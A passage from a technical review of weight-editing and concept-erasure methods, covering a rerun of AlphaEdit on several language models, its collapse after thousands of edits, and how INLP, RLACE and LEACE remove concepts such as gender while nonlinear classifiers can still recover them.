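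Efficacy, generalization and specificity in the rerun are within about a point of the original results. Fluency is 8% to 16% lower, and consistency is between a third and a fifteenth of the original. Suresh and Hariharan found that the edited models wrote incoherent text.

Both results can be true because the first three scores only compare the probabilities of two fixed answers. If the model gives Rome a probability of 0.002 and Paris 0.001, and spreads the rest over nonsense words, the edit still counts as a success. When the model writes freely, it picks from those nonsense words at every step, and each pick becomes part of the input for the next step.

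However, a fault in the code could produce the same pattern. The released text-generation function starts from the length of the shortest prompt in a batch, which may misalign the stored attention data for longer prompts. The probability tests don't use this function, so the fault would lower only fluency and consistency. In the rerun, Llama 3 had a fluency of 569 and a consistency of 3.6 even before editing, whereas Fang and colleagues measured a fluency of 635 for the unedited model, so the edits did not cause at least part of the gap.

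Suresh and Hariharan replaced the function with the standard one from the Hugging Face library and ran the prompts one at a time. Consistency for the unedited models moved closer to the published values, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text. This suggests that editing damaged the models, though the researchers could not rule out another fault in the code.

Results from other teams suggest that AlphaEdit doesn't generally ruin a model's text. *MetaKE* (2026) reports a fluency of 618 and a consistency of 42 for AlphaEdit, in results that closely match the original ones for GPT-J. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) made 5,000 single edits to Llama 3.1 8B with AlphaEdit. The model still solved 66.4% of the grade-school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, down from 77.8%. It could hardly have done so without writing several coherent steps in a row. But Kwon and colleagues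 tuned the projection threshold for each model, so their edits differed from those in the rerun.

### Five newer models

Suresh and Hariharan used the same settings of 2,000 edits in batches of 100 for the newer models.

| Model | CounterFact efficacy, before → after | CounterFact specificity, before → after | zsRE efficacy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.65 → 99.80 | 84.0 → 80.0 | 40.9 → 96.8 |
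| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.20 → 97.45 | 87.1 → 66.5 | 32.7 → 92.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.25 → 91.70 | 85.1 → 60.0 | 29.9 → 88.0 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 46.35 → 48.85 | 54.5 → 49.7 | 2.2 → 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12.80 → 45.25 | 86.1 → 55.2 | 10.9 → 0.4 |

Qwen2.5 lost only four points of specificity, less than any of the original models. Its zsRE specificity rose from 37.2% to 46.3%, so the edits changed its answers to unrelated questions, though for the better.

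Phi-3 scored close to chance before any edits. After "The capital of France is", it gave Paris a probability of 0.00014 and Berlin 0.00017, yet it wrote fluent and accurate text when prompted. Suresh and Hariharan suspect its fused matrices, which are several weight matrices stacked into one. But multiplying by a stacked matrix gives the same numbers as multiplying by each part separately, so stacking alone cannot change the keys.

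A scoring error seems more likely. According to the study's diagnostics, the tokenizer splits " Paris" into two tokens. In the Llama 2 vocabulary, which Phi-3 shares, the first is a bare space. The model normally writes "Paris" as a single token within a sentence, so the test may have looked up the wrong tokens. The Phi-3 result is therefore weak evidence about AlphaEdit.

Suresh and Hariharan found and fixed a similar error for Gemma 2, whose tokenizer puts a start-of-text marker before every string. With the marker removed, the unedited model gave Paris a probability of 0.20 and Berlin 0.0001, but the editing results stayed poor. Efficacy and specificity both moved toward 50%, which is typical of a ruined model. If the edits had failed to take effect, efficacy would have stayed near 13% and specificity near 86%.

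### What normalization after the MLP changes

Suresh and Hariharan trace the failure to a step that most of the other models lack. Gemma 2 normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the MLP's contribution is m = N(W k) instead of m = W k. In the form that *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) gives for Gemma 2, N divides a vector y by its root mean square,

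RMS(y) = √((y₁² + … + y_d²) / d),

and multiplies each entry by a learned gain.

If the edit D satisfies D k = 0 for a preserved key k, it doesn't change W k, so the normalized output N(W k) doesn't change either. AlphaEdit's preservation theorem therefore holds in Gemma 2 under the same conditions as elsewhere. The normalized output can change only for keys where the edit already changes W k, so Suresh and Hariharan's worry that the guarantee may not carry over to the normalized output applies only to those keys.

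AlphaEdit, like MEMIT, first finds a vector r to add to the residual stream, then changes W so that the MLP's output moves from W k toward W k + r. This insertion step assumes that adding r to the MLP's output adds r to the stream. The assumption fails in Gemma 2, which applies a normalization N to the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, so the stream changes by N(W k + r) − N(W k) instead.

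Suppose the gain is 1 and the MLP's output is (3, 4). Its root mean square is 3.54, so N sends it to (0.85, 1.13). Adding r = (3, −4) gives (6, 0), which N sends to (1.41, 0). The stream changes by (0.57, −1.13), which is about a quarter of the intended length and points in a slightly different direction. Adding r = (3, 4) instead doubles the MLP's output but doesn't change the stream.

The edit can also overshoot when the raw MLP output is small. An output of (0.03, 0.04) normalizes to the same (0.85, 1.13). Adding r = (0.3, −0.4) gives (0.33, −0.36), which normalizes to (0.96, −1.04). The stream then moves by (0.11, −2.17), more than four times as far as intended. Repeated overshooting would explain a ruined model better than edits that are too weak, but Suresh and Hariharan did not measure whether Gemma 2's raw MLP outputs are small enough for this to happen.

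They present normalization as a hypothesis. They do not know whether it is the only cause, or whether Gemma 2's low scores before editing are a sign that the model is easily damaged.

### Edits to other models with this design

The design is fairly common. OLMo 2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, also normalizes the MLP's output before the addition (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). OLMo 3 keeps this structure, according to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists GLM-4 among the models that, like Gemma 2, normalize both the inputs and outputs of each block.

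Kwon and colleagues edited OLMo 2 7B with much better results. After 5,000 AlphaEdit edits made one at a time, the model predicted 72.5% of the new answers' tokens correctly, compared with 82.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. OLMo's GSM8K score fell only from 77.3% to 73.9%. With MEMIT, the first ten sequential edits all succeeded. Normalizing the output may make edits less effective, but it doesn't prevent them or necessarily ruin the model.

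Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, also used MEMIT on Gemma 2 2B itself to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, and Rome became the model's top answer. They edited one fact per copy of the model, so their work doesn't show what 2,000 edits would do. In *EAMET* (2025), MEMIT reached 93.0% efficacy on the first-generation Gemma 7B, which suggests that the Gemma family's tokenizer is not an obstacle once the code handles it correctly.

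The choice of layers could be another cause. Suresh and Hariharan used a rule of thumb for the newer models, choosing layers between 15% and 30% of the way up the network. Kwon and colleagues used causal tracing to choose layers 9 to 14 of 32 in OLMo 2 and 12 to 17 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, mostly above that range.

One way around the problem is to compute the target below the normalization step. *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives each target from the gradient at the edited module, then solves for the weight change in closed form. If the module is the MLP's second matrix, backpropagation passes through the normalization first, so the target accounts for the normalization to first order. One of the six models tested is a Gemma model. Running the same 2,000 edits on Gemma 2 with targets computed above and below the normalization would show how much of the failure the normalization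 causes.

### From 2,000 to 10,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan continued the CounterFact runs on four models. Their standard errors imply that they scored every edit made up to each point.

| Model | Efficacy after 2,000 | After 5,000 | After 10,000 | Specificity after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.25 | 49.02 | 69.35 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.45 | 48.24 | 47.51 | 44.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.50 | 49.22 | 48.48 | 51.8 |
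| GPT-J | 99.80 | 48.28 | 97.83 | 62.2 |

All four models fall to chance by 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have become saturated, leaving too little room for new facts. But GPT-J then recovers almost completely, and they say the recovery could be an artifact of the evaluation.

A real recovery of this size is hard to believe. An efficacy of 97.83% means that 9,783 of the 10,000 edits worked. Even if all of the last 5,000 worked, 4,783 of the first 5,000 must have worked too, but only 2,414 of those had worked at the halfway point. At least 2,369 failed edits would have had to start working while the editor was inserting other facts. Nothing in AlphaEdit's formula would repair them, since its history term only penalizes changes to the outputs for old keys.

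The same study's general tests also cast doubt on the scores at 5,000 edits. After that many edits, GPT-J scored 0.77 on sentiment classification and 0.68 on yes-or-no reading questions, up from 0.75 and 0.57 before editing. Llama 3 8B's poor result at 10,000 edits is more credible because its scores on the general tests had also collapsed by then. So AlphaEdit deteriorates on Llama 3 8B by 10,000 edits, but the evidence for a shared breaking point at 5,000 is weak.

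If saturation caused the breakdown, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL should break after different numbers of edits, because GPT-J's keys have more than twice as many entries. AlphaEdit also computes its projection only once, so the set of allowed directions doesn't shrink as edits accumulate.

In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for sudden collapse, in which larger edited weights lead to larger target vectors and these enlarge the weights further, so both can grow almost exponentially. Rescaling each target to a norm taken from the original model let several editors make more than four times as many edits before failing. Rescaling creates no room in the null space, so saturation can't be the main cause of collapse where rescaling works.

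Long runs of edits can cause collapse, but the number of edits it takes varies. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports that AlphaEdit's success rate on Llama 3 was only 2% after 7,000 zsRE edits. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) used 15,000 edits for Llama 3 8B but stopped at 5,000 for Qwen2.5 7B because further updates caused severe collapse.

### General ability and refusals

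After every 1,000 edits, Suresh and Hariharan also tested the models on BoolQ and XSTest. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no reading questions. XSTest mixes unsafe requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that sound unsafe. The table gives Llama 3 8B's F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Edits | Sentiment | MMLU | BoolQ | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3,000 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
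| 5,000 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 6,000 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The small losses up to 3,000 edits agree fairly well with the original paper. BoolQ and XSTest scores then drop sharply between 5,000 and 6,000 edits.

The XSTest score of 0.33 is probably a floor. On a task with two equally common classes, a model that always gives the same answer has an F1 of 0.67 for one class and 0 for the other, which averages 0.33. The score is the same whether the model refuses everything or complies with everything. Suresh and Hariharan describe GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B as almost perfectly stable on XSTest after an initial drop, but both stayed at 0.33 throughout, probably because they had no remaining ability on the task.

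For Llama 3.2 3B, too, the editing scores were a poor measure of general ability. After 1,000 edits, its sentiment score had fallen from 0.85 to 0.33 and its MMLU score from 0.54 to 0.16. Yet after 2,000 edits, its CounterFact efficacy was 97.45%, and its specificity was close to that of GPT-2 XL.

Kwon and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3 8B. After 5,000 AlphaEdit edits made one at a time, the model still predicted 81.4% of the new answers' tokens correctly, but its GSM8K score had fallen from 88.2% to 0.2%. They attributed the drop to the Wikipedia sample used to compute the projection, which contains little mathematics or code. When they replaced it with text that the model itself had generated, Qwen3 scored about 57% on GSM8K after the same number of edits, while specificity fell from 57.3% to 36.9%.

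## Gender erased for linear classifiers and recovered by a softmax (INLP and RLACE)

The methods so far write facts into a weight matrix. Concept erasure instead changes a model's activations to remove a concept from them. For example, someone who screens job applications with a language model might want vectors that describe an applicant's experience but not their gender.

Early methods removed a single direction from word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. An obvious choice was the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested embeddings after an earlier method had removed this direction from all words that aren't inherently gendered. They sorted the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender associations into two clusters, and the clusters still matched gender with 92.5% accuracy. A nonlinear classifier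 trained on 1,000 words predicted the original association of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before the removal. For example, "nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", although it was no longer closer to "she" than to "he".

### Removing one classifier's directions after another (INLP)

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let the data determine the directions. Their method, INLP (Iterative Null-space Projection), first trains a linear classifier W₀ to predict gender from the vectors. It then projects every vector x onto the null space of W₀, using a projection matrix P₀ for which

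W₀ P₀ x = 0.

W₀ can no longer predict gender, but a new linear classifier may still predict it from other directions. INLP therefore trains a second classifier on the projected vectors, projects again, and repeats this until no new linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common gender. The combined matrix P projects onto the space of vectors that every trained classifier maps to zero. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension.

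AlphaEdit applies the same kind of projection to weight changes, whereas INLP applies it to the activations themselves.

INLP is only partly closed-form, because finding the projection P takes repeated training. Applying P is a single matrix multiplication, and since W(Px) = (WP)x, an editor can replace any weight matrix W that comes directly after P with WP.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units still reached 85.0%. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so the failure of one nonlinear classifier doesn't show that the gender information is gone.

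### A game between a projection and a predictor (RLACE)

Each INLP round removes the direction that best predicts the concept, which isn't always the direction whose removal hurts prediction most. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, therefore treat erasure as a game:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀ P xₙ).

One player chooses a linear predictor θ to minimize the loss ℓ, while the other chooses a projection P, which can remove only k directions, to maximize the loss.

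If the concept y is a number and ℓ is the squared error, the game has a closed-form solution. Let the rows of X be the vectors, centered at zero, and let c = Xᵀy, which is proportional to their covariance with y. The best projection that removes one direction is

P = I − c cᵀ / (cᵀc).

INLP would instead start by removing the regression direction (XᵀX)⁻¹c. If XᵀX = diag(4, 1) and c = (1, 1), as in the ROME example, that direction is (0.25, 1). What remains lies along (4, −1), whose dot product with c is 3, so a linear predictor can still use it. A second round removes that direction too and leaves nothing. The closed-form solution removes (1, 1), and the remaining direction (1, −1) has a dot product of 0 with c, so one round is enough and one of the two dimensions is kept.

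For classification, Ravfogel and colleagues found no closed form. Their method, RLACE (Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure), lets P be any weighted average of projections and alternates gradient steps for the two players. They describe the relaxed game as convex–concave, a kind that is usually easy to solve. But for a fixed θ, the second player is maximizing cross-entropy, which is convex in P, so the alternating steps are not guaranteed to find the best projection. The evidence that RLACE protects against linear classifiers therefore comes from tests.

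Those tests went well. The Bias in Bios dataset contains short biographies from the web, each labeled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. The team turned the biographies into vectors with BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once, and trained linear classifiers on those vectors. Always guessing the more common gender would give 53.5% accuracy.

| Projection | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
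|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0 | 79.1 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| RLACE, 1 direction | 52.5 | 78.9 |

RLACE needed to remove only one direction where INLP removed about a hundred, so it did much less damage to profession prediction. But it protected no better against nonlinear classifiers. On GloVe, both a small ReLU network and a support vector machine with a radial kernel recovered gender with more than 90% accuracy.

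*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) used a single projection based on the class means to protect against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. A theorem in *LEACE* about equal class means later explained why this works.

### The claim about later linear layers

Both papers warn that nonlinear classifiers can recover the concept, so users should pass the projected vectors only to a linear classifier, such as the last layer of a network. This seemed safe because, according to *Null It Out*, a last layer trained on these vectors "cannot take Z into account when making its predictions", where Z is the protected attribute.

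The same paper tested this on the biographies, using 300 rounds of INLP on BERT vectors. For each profession, the team compared how often the classifier correctly identified its male and female members. The typical gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095. The remaining gap shows that linear guarding does not ensure fair treatment. It doesn't refute the claim, because a classifier's predictions can be independent of gender overall and still be wrong more often for women in some professions.

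The claim would hold if the activations were statistically independent of gender, because by the data-processing inequality every function of them, however nonlinear, would then be independent of gender too. This is the erasure counterpart of the first section's theorem about outputs that stay exactly the same. Linear guardedness is weaker than independence, and *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) works out how much of the claim still holds under it.

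They measure leakage with V-information, where V is a family of predictors:

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X).

H_V(Z) is the lowest cross-entropy loss that predictors in V can reach without seeing X, and H_V(Z | X) is the lowest they can reach with it. With equal numbers of men and women, complete recovery of gender amounts to 1 bit. A representation is ε-guarded if its V-information is below ε. In log-linear guardedness, V contains the log-linear models, which compute linear scores and turn them into probabilities with a softmax or logistic function.

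If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information, and no later processing can increase it. If V is a smaller family, processing can increase V-information by converting information into a form that the predictors in V can use.

### Why two classes leak little

Suppose a sentiment classifier sorts ε-guarded vectors into positive and negative. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell prove that the predicted class alone leaks less than ε of information about gender.

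The person can guess gender from the predicted class in only four ways: take "positive" to mean a woman, take it to mean a man, always answer "woman", or always answer "man". The first two rules divide the vectors with a single linear cut, and the last two don't divide them. A rule that worked would therefore be a linear gender classifier, which guardedness excludes.

The proof assumes that gender and the predicted class each have two values and that no vector lies exactly on the classifier's boundary. It also restricts V to predictors that output only two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ. The loss of such a predictor depends only on how many labels it gets right, so guardedness limits its accuracy.

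That last assumption is necessary. The first section's one-coordinate example (±1 for women, 0 for men) satisfies ordinary linear guardedness, yet the predictions of a classifier that cuts at 0.5 leak 0.31 of the possible 1 bit about gender. An eraser that only equalizes the class means can therefore leave information that even a two-class linear classifier reveals.

A companion result applies when the data contain equally many men and women and no linear classifier predicts gender with accuracy more than ε above 50%. The shares of men and women that a two-class linear classifier puts into either class then differ by at most 2ε. With ε = 0.02, the difference is at most four percentage points.

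### Four clusters and a softmax

The proof fails with more than two classes. A multiclass linear classifier computes one linear score per class, and guardedness applies to those scores. But choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step, which the earlier argument did not account for.

Suppose the data form four equally common clusters in a plane. The concept is present in the clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent in those at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The mean is (0, 0) with or without the concept, so the data are linearly guarded. Suppose also that a four-class softmax has the weight vectors α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1), with α > 0.

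| Cluster | Concept | Scores of classes 1 to 4 | Chosen class | ReLU(x₁+x₂) + ReLU(−x₁−x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Present | 2α, 0, −2α, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | Absent | 0, 2α, 0, −2α | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | Present | −2α, 0, 2α, 0 | 3 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | Absent | 0, −2α, 0, 2α | 4 | 0 |

Each class's score averages zero whether or not the concept is present, so no single score helps a linear predictor. But the chosen class identifies the quadrant, and classes 1 and 3 mean that the concept is present. With α = 3, the softmax gives the chosen class a probability of 99.5%. The predictions leak the full bit, whereas the best two-class cut leaks only 0.31 bits because it can only separate one cluster from the other three.

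Three classes would be enough here. If their scores are x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂ and a constant 1, the first class scores highest at (1, 1), the second at (−1, −1), and the third at the two clusters without the concept.

The last column shows that two ReLU units can do the same. An MLP layer has thousands of such units, so linear erasure in the middle of a network doesn't guarantee that the next layer can't recover the concept.

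Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell generalize the example. They show that if several linear cuts divide the space into K regions, each containing only one value of the concept, then the predictions of some K-class log-linear model reveal the concept almost completely. Real activations may not be arranged this way, so how often this happens is an empirical question.

### What the biographies experiment found

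They tested it on the Bias in Bios biographies, again with BERT vectors, and guarded gender with RLACE. After the projection, log-linear models predicted gender with accuracy no more than 2% above the majority rate.

The first experiment used 15 randomly chosen pairs of professions and two kinds of two-class classifier. The ordinary classifiers learned to tell the two professions apart. The researchers trained each adversarial classifier together with a second model that predicted gender from the classifier's output, so that the two classes would reveal as much about gender as possible. The adversarial classifiers leaked some gender information on held-out biographies, so RLACE's protection didn't carry over perfectly to new data. The ordinary classifiers leaked much less, and the researchers judged the protection decent in practice.

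In the second experiment, the adversarial classifier had up to 64 classes. With four to eight, its predicted classes revealed almost all the information about gender.

This result shows only that recovery is possible, because the adversarial classifier no longer predicts professions. Together with the second model, it amounts to a small nonlinear network with four to eight hidden units, so its success is consistent with the 85% that a ReLU network reached on GloVe in 2020. The new finding is that the predicted class alone is enough to recover gender, even though the classifier is an ordinary softmax layer.

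A classifier trained only to predict profession from guarded vectors should leak far less about gender than this. But the researchers measured such classifiers only on pairs of professions, where the two-class theorem comes closest to applying, so it is unknown how much one for all 28 professions would leak.

### Properties that reappear in later layers

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) had already found a sign that erased information could come back inside a network. It used INLP to find out which grammatical properties BERT relies on when it predicts words. Removing part-of-speech information (such as whether a word is a noun or a verb) from the final layer lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%.

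They then removed part-of-speech information at one layer and trained linear probes on the layers above. When BERT could see the word and the removal was in one of the first seven layers, the later probes scored only 5.7 to 12.7 points below normal. When the word was hidden and the removal was at the second layer, the later probes scored 32.7% to 42.1%, close to the 31.8% from always guessing the most common tag.

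A visible word largely determines its own part of speech, so later layers could recover the tag from the information left in the word's vector. Neighboring words may also have helped, since INLP edits each vector only to prevent prediction of that word's own tag.

### When the probe removes the wrong thing

Erasure can also go wrong at the first step, when the method trains a classifier to locate the concept. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) studied vectors in which some coordinates encode the concept and others encode the main task. They proved that a classifier trained to maximize the margin can put weight on the task coordinates, even when the concept coordinates alone would give perfect accuracy, if the task coordinates also predict the concept for the examples nearest the boundary.

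For example, let the first coordinate describe profession and the second gender, and suppose the gender probe learns the weights (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Two people in the same profession have the vectors (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). Projecting out the probe's direction turns these into (−0.16, 0.12) and (0.8, −0.6). A profession classifier that uses only the sign of the first coordinate gave both people the same label before the projection, but now it separates them by gender.

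Kumar and colleagues saw this happen with artificial sentences. The task was to detect number words, and the concept to remove was sentence length, which the classifier didn't use at the start. When length and the task label agreed in 80% of the data, about seven INLP projections made the classifier sensitive enough to length that changing it shifted the predicted probability by about 25%. Further projections reduced its accuracy to chance. On MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another, INLP also reduced classifiers to random guessing whenever the concept and the task were correlated.

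The task classifier stayed frozen in these experiments. The fairness procedure in *Null It Out* retrains the last layer after projecting, which may repair some of the damage. Amnesic probing has no such step, and a drop in accuracy is taken as evidence that the model was using the property. Kumar and colleagues showed that accuracy can drop even when the model wasn't using the property.

### Later attempts to stop nonlinear classifiers

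*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) extends the RLACE game to a nonlinear feature space. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against predictors that are linear in that same space. They tested INLP and some later erasers on the biographies, using several nonlinear classifiers. Even the best of these erasers left gender accuracy 8 points above chance on BERT's original vectors and 14 points above chance after BERT was fine-tuned to predict professions.

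*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) described the general task as "largely an open problem". In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) have since proved a guarantee against all classifiers, linear or not. The guarantee requires an encoder whose output is independent of the concept, and a decoder that rebuilds the original vector exactly from that output and the concept's value. They note that training is not guaranteed to meet either condition.

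Their theorem also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept being erased. Biographies don't fit that assumption. If most of the nurses in a dataset are women, a vector that preserves profession perfectly also contains some information about gender, so erasing gender completely has to reduce accuracy on professions somewhat.

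## The smallest change that defeats every linear classifier (LEACE)

LEACE (Least-Squares Concept Erasure) computes its edit from means and covariances, so it needs no training, unlike INLP and RLACE. Its edit moves the activations the least of all edits of the form Px + b that leave a concept linearly guarded.

### Guardedness, equal means and zero covariance

*LEACE* proves that linear guardedness is equivalent to equal class means. Suppose first that the means are equal, and take any linear predictor b + Wx. Its average prediction is b + W E[X] for every class. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction, so the constant guess b + W E[X] does at least as well as the predictor.

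For the other direction, let pᵢ be the share of class i. Under cross-entropy, the best constant guess gives class i the probability pᵢ. Starting from that guess, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to row i of W is

pᵢ (E[X] − E[X | Z = i]).

If any class mean differs from the overall mean, this derivative is not zero, and a small change to W gives a predictor that beats every constant guess. Guardedness therefore requires the class means to be equal.

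The covariance between X and the indicator of class i is the same expression with the opposite sign, so zero covariance between the representation and the label is a third way to state the condition.

For a concept with two values, let c be the covariance of X with Z. An edit Px + b changes this covariance to Pc, and b has no effect on it. The edit guards the concept exactly when

Pc = 0.

Since c points along the difference between the two class means, one projection that removes this difference is enough. For a concept with more than two values, c becomes a matrix with one column per class, and P must map every column to zero.

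### Whiten, project, unwhiten

Many matrices satisfy Pc = 0, including P = 0, which erases everything. LEACE chooses the one that minimizes E‖PX − X‖².

Assume that X has mean zero, and let C be its covariance matrix. The vector Y = C^(−1/2) X is called whitened, because its entries are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. In terms of Y, the original vector is C^(1/2) Y and the edited one is AY, with A = P C^(1/2). The error then becomes a distance between two matrices:

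E‖AY − C^(1/2) Y‖² = ‖A − C^(1/2)‖².

The constraint becomes A u = 0, where u = C^(−1/2) c is the whitened concept direction. The nearest matrix to C^(1/2) that satisfies it is C^(1/2) (I − Q), where Q = u uᵀ / (uᵀu) projects onto u. Undoing the whitening gives

P = C^(1/2) (I − Q) C^(−1/2) = I − c (C⁻¹c)ᵀ / (cᵀC⁻¹c).

If X has a nonzero mean, LEACE subtracts the mean before the edit and adds it back afterward. If C has no inverse, LEACE uses a pseudoinverse instead.

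The result is the ROME update applied to the identity matrix, with c as the key and zero as the value.

The same P stays optimal however one weights the entries of the error δ, because each row of A can be optimized separately. *LEACE* proves this for every squared norm δᵀMδ. If the downstream layers had the same Jacobian J for every input, setting M = JᵀJ shows that LEACE would also minimize the mean squared change in their output. In a real network J varies with the input, so this result doesn't carry over.

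### A worked example

Let Z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let S be independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and let X = (S + Z, S). Only the first coordinate is correlated with Z, so c = (1, 0). The covariance matrix C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), which gives C⁻¹c = (1, −1) and cᵀC⁻¹c = 1. The LEACE matrix P therefore has rows (0, 1) and (0, 1), and

PX = (S, S).

The edit changes only the first coordinate, by Z, so the mean squared error is 1. The orthogonal projection that removes c returns (0, S) instead. Its error is the variance of S + Z, which is 2.

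Both edits move each point horizontally, parallel to c. Orthogonal removal moves it to the vertical axis, while LEACE moves it to the diagonal, because the second coordinate still contains S and can be used to partly reconstruct the first. A projection is called oblique when it moves points at a slant to the line where they land. Orthogonal projection finds the nearest point on a given line, but guardedness determines only the direction that P must map to zero, not which line to use.

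Engineers often use the orthogonal version to suppress a behavior. They take the difference between the mean activations with and without the behavior, then remove that direction. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is the LEACE edit when the activations have mean zero and an identity covariance matrix. It also proves that subtracting LEACE's correction twice is the smallest edit that reverses the activations' covariance with the concept. In the example, this turns (S + Z, S) into (S − Z, S).

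Now suppose the spread of S depends on Z. Let S be +1.4 or −1.4 when Z = +1, and +0.2 or −0.2 when Z = −1, with the signs equally likely. S still has mean 0 in both classes and variance 1 overall, so C and c are unchanged and LEACE makes the same edit.

| Z | Original X | After LEACE | Size of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (2.4, 1.4) | (1.4, 1.4) | 1.4 |
| +1 | (−0.4, −1.4) | (−1.4, −1.4) | 1.4 |
| −1 | (−0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 |
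| −1 | (−1.2, −0.2) | (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 |

Both classes average (0, 0) after the edit, so no linear predictor can do better than a constant one. But the size of S still determines Z exactly, and two ReLU units can compute that size, as they did for the four clusters in the previous section. LEACE uses only means and covariances, which are the same here as in the harmless case.

### Information the model has and information it uses

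A probe that reads part of speech from a layer shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. To test this, *LEACE* repeated the amnesic probing experiment on a BERT model with 18 part-of-speech tags. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, while LEACE removed only 17. After INLP, a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

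The two methods also gave different results for where the tags matter. INLP hurt word prediction most at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect before layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. Linear probes read part of speech best from earlier layers. BERT may compute the tags early and use them late. Alternatively, later layers may rebuild the tags after an early erasure, as Elazar and colleagues had observed, while almost no layers remain to do so after an erasure at layer 11.

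Concept scrubbing deals with the second possibility by erasing the concept at every layer. The editor fits LEACE at the first layer, applies it, runs the edited activations through that layer, and then fits the next eraser. Fitting all the erasers on the original model could fail, because each edit changes the activations in later layers. MEMIT recomputes its keys for the same reason.

The team scrubbed part of speech from seven language models, using about 4 million tokens to fit the erasers and about 4 million more to test them. A tagging program supplied the labels. One control removed the same number of random directions. Another used SAL (Spectral Attribute Removal), an orthogonal projection that also guarantees linear guardedness. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

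| Model | Unedited | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

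The researchers conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech, and that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated that reliance. Comparing the two methods supports the second claim well, since both give the same guarantee and differ only in how much they damage other information.

The size of the effect is less certain. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than token frequencies alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still use those frequencies, so the scrubbing must have damaged something else too. The random control is also weak. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, 17 random directions hold about 0.4% of the variance on average, so removing them is a much smaller edit than LEACE. But the measured loss could also be too low, because the layers may still use part-of-speech information that survives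 in nonlinear form.

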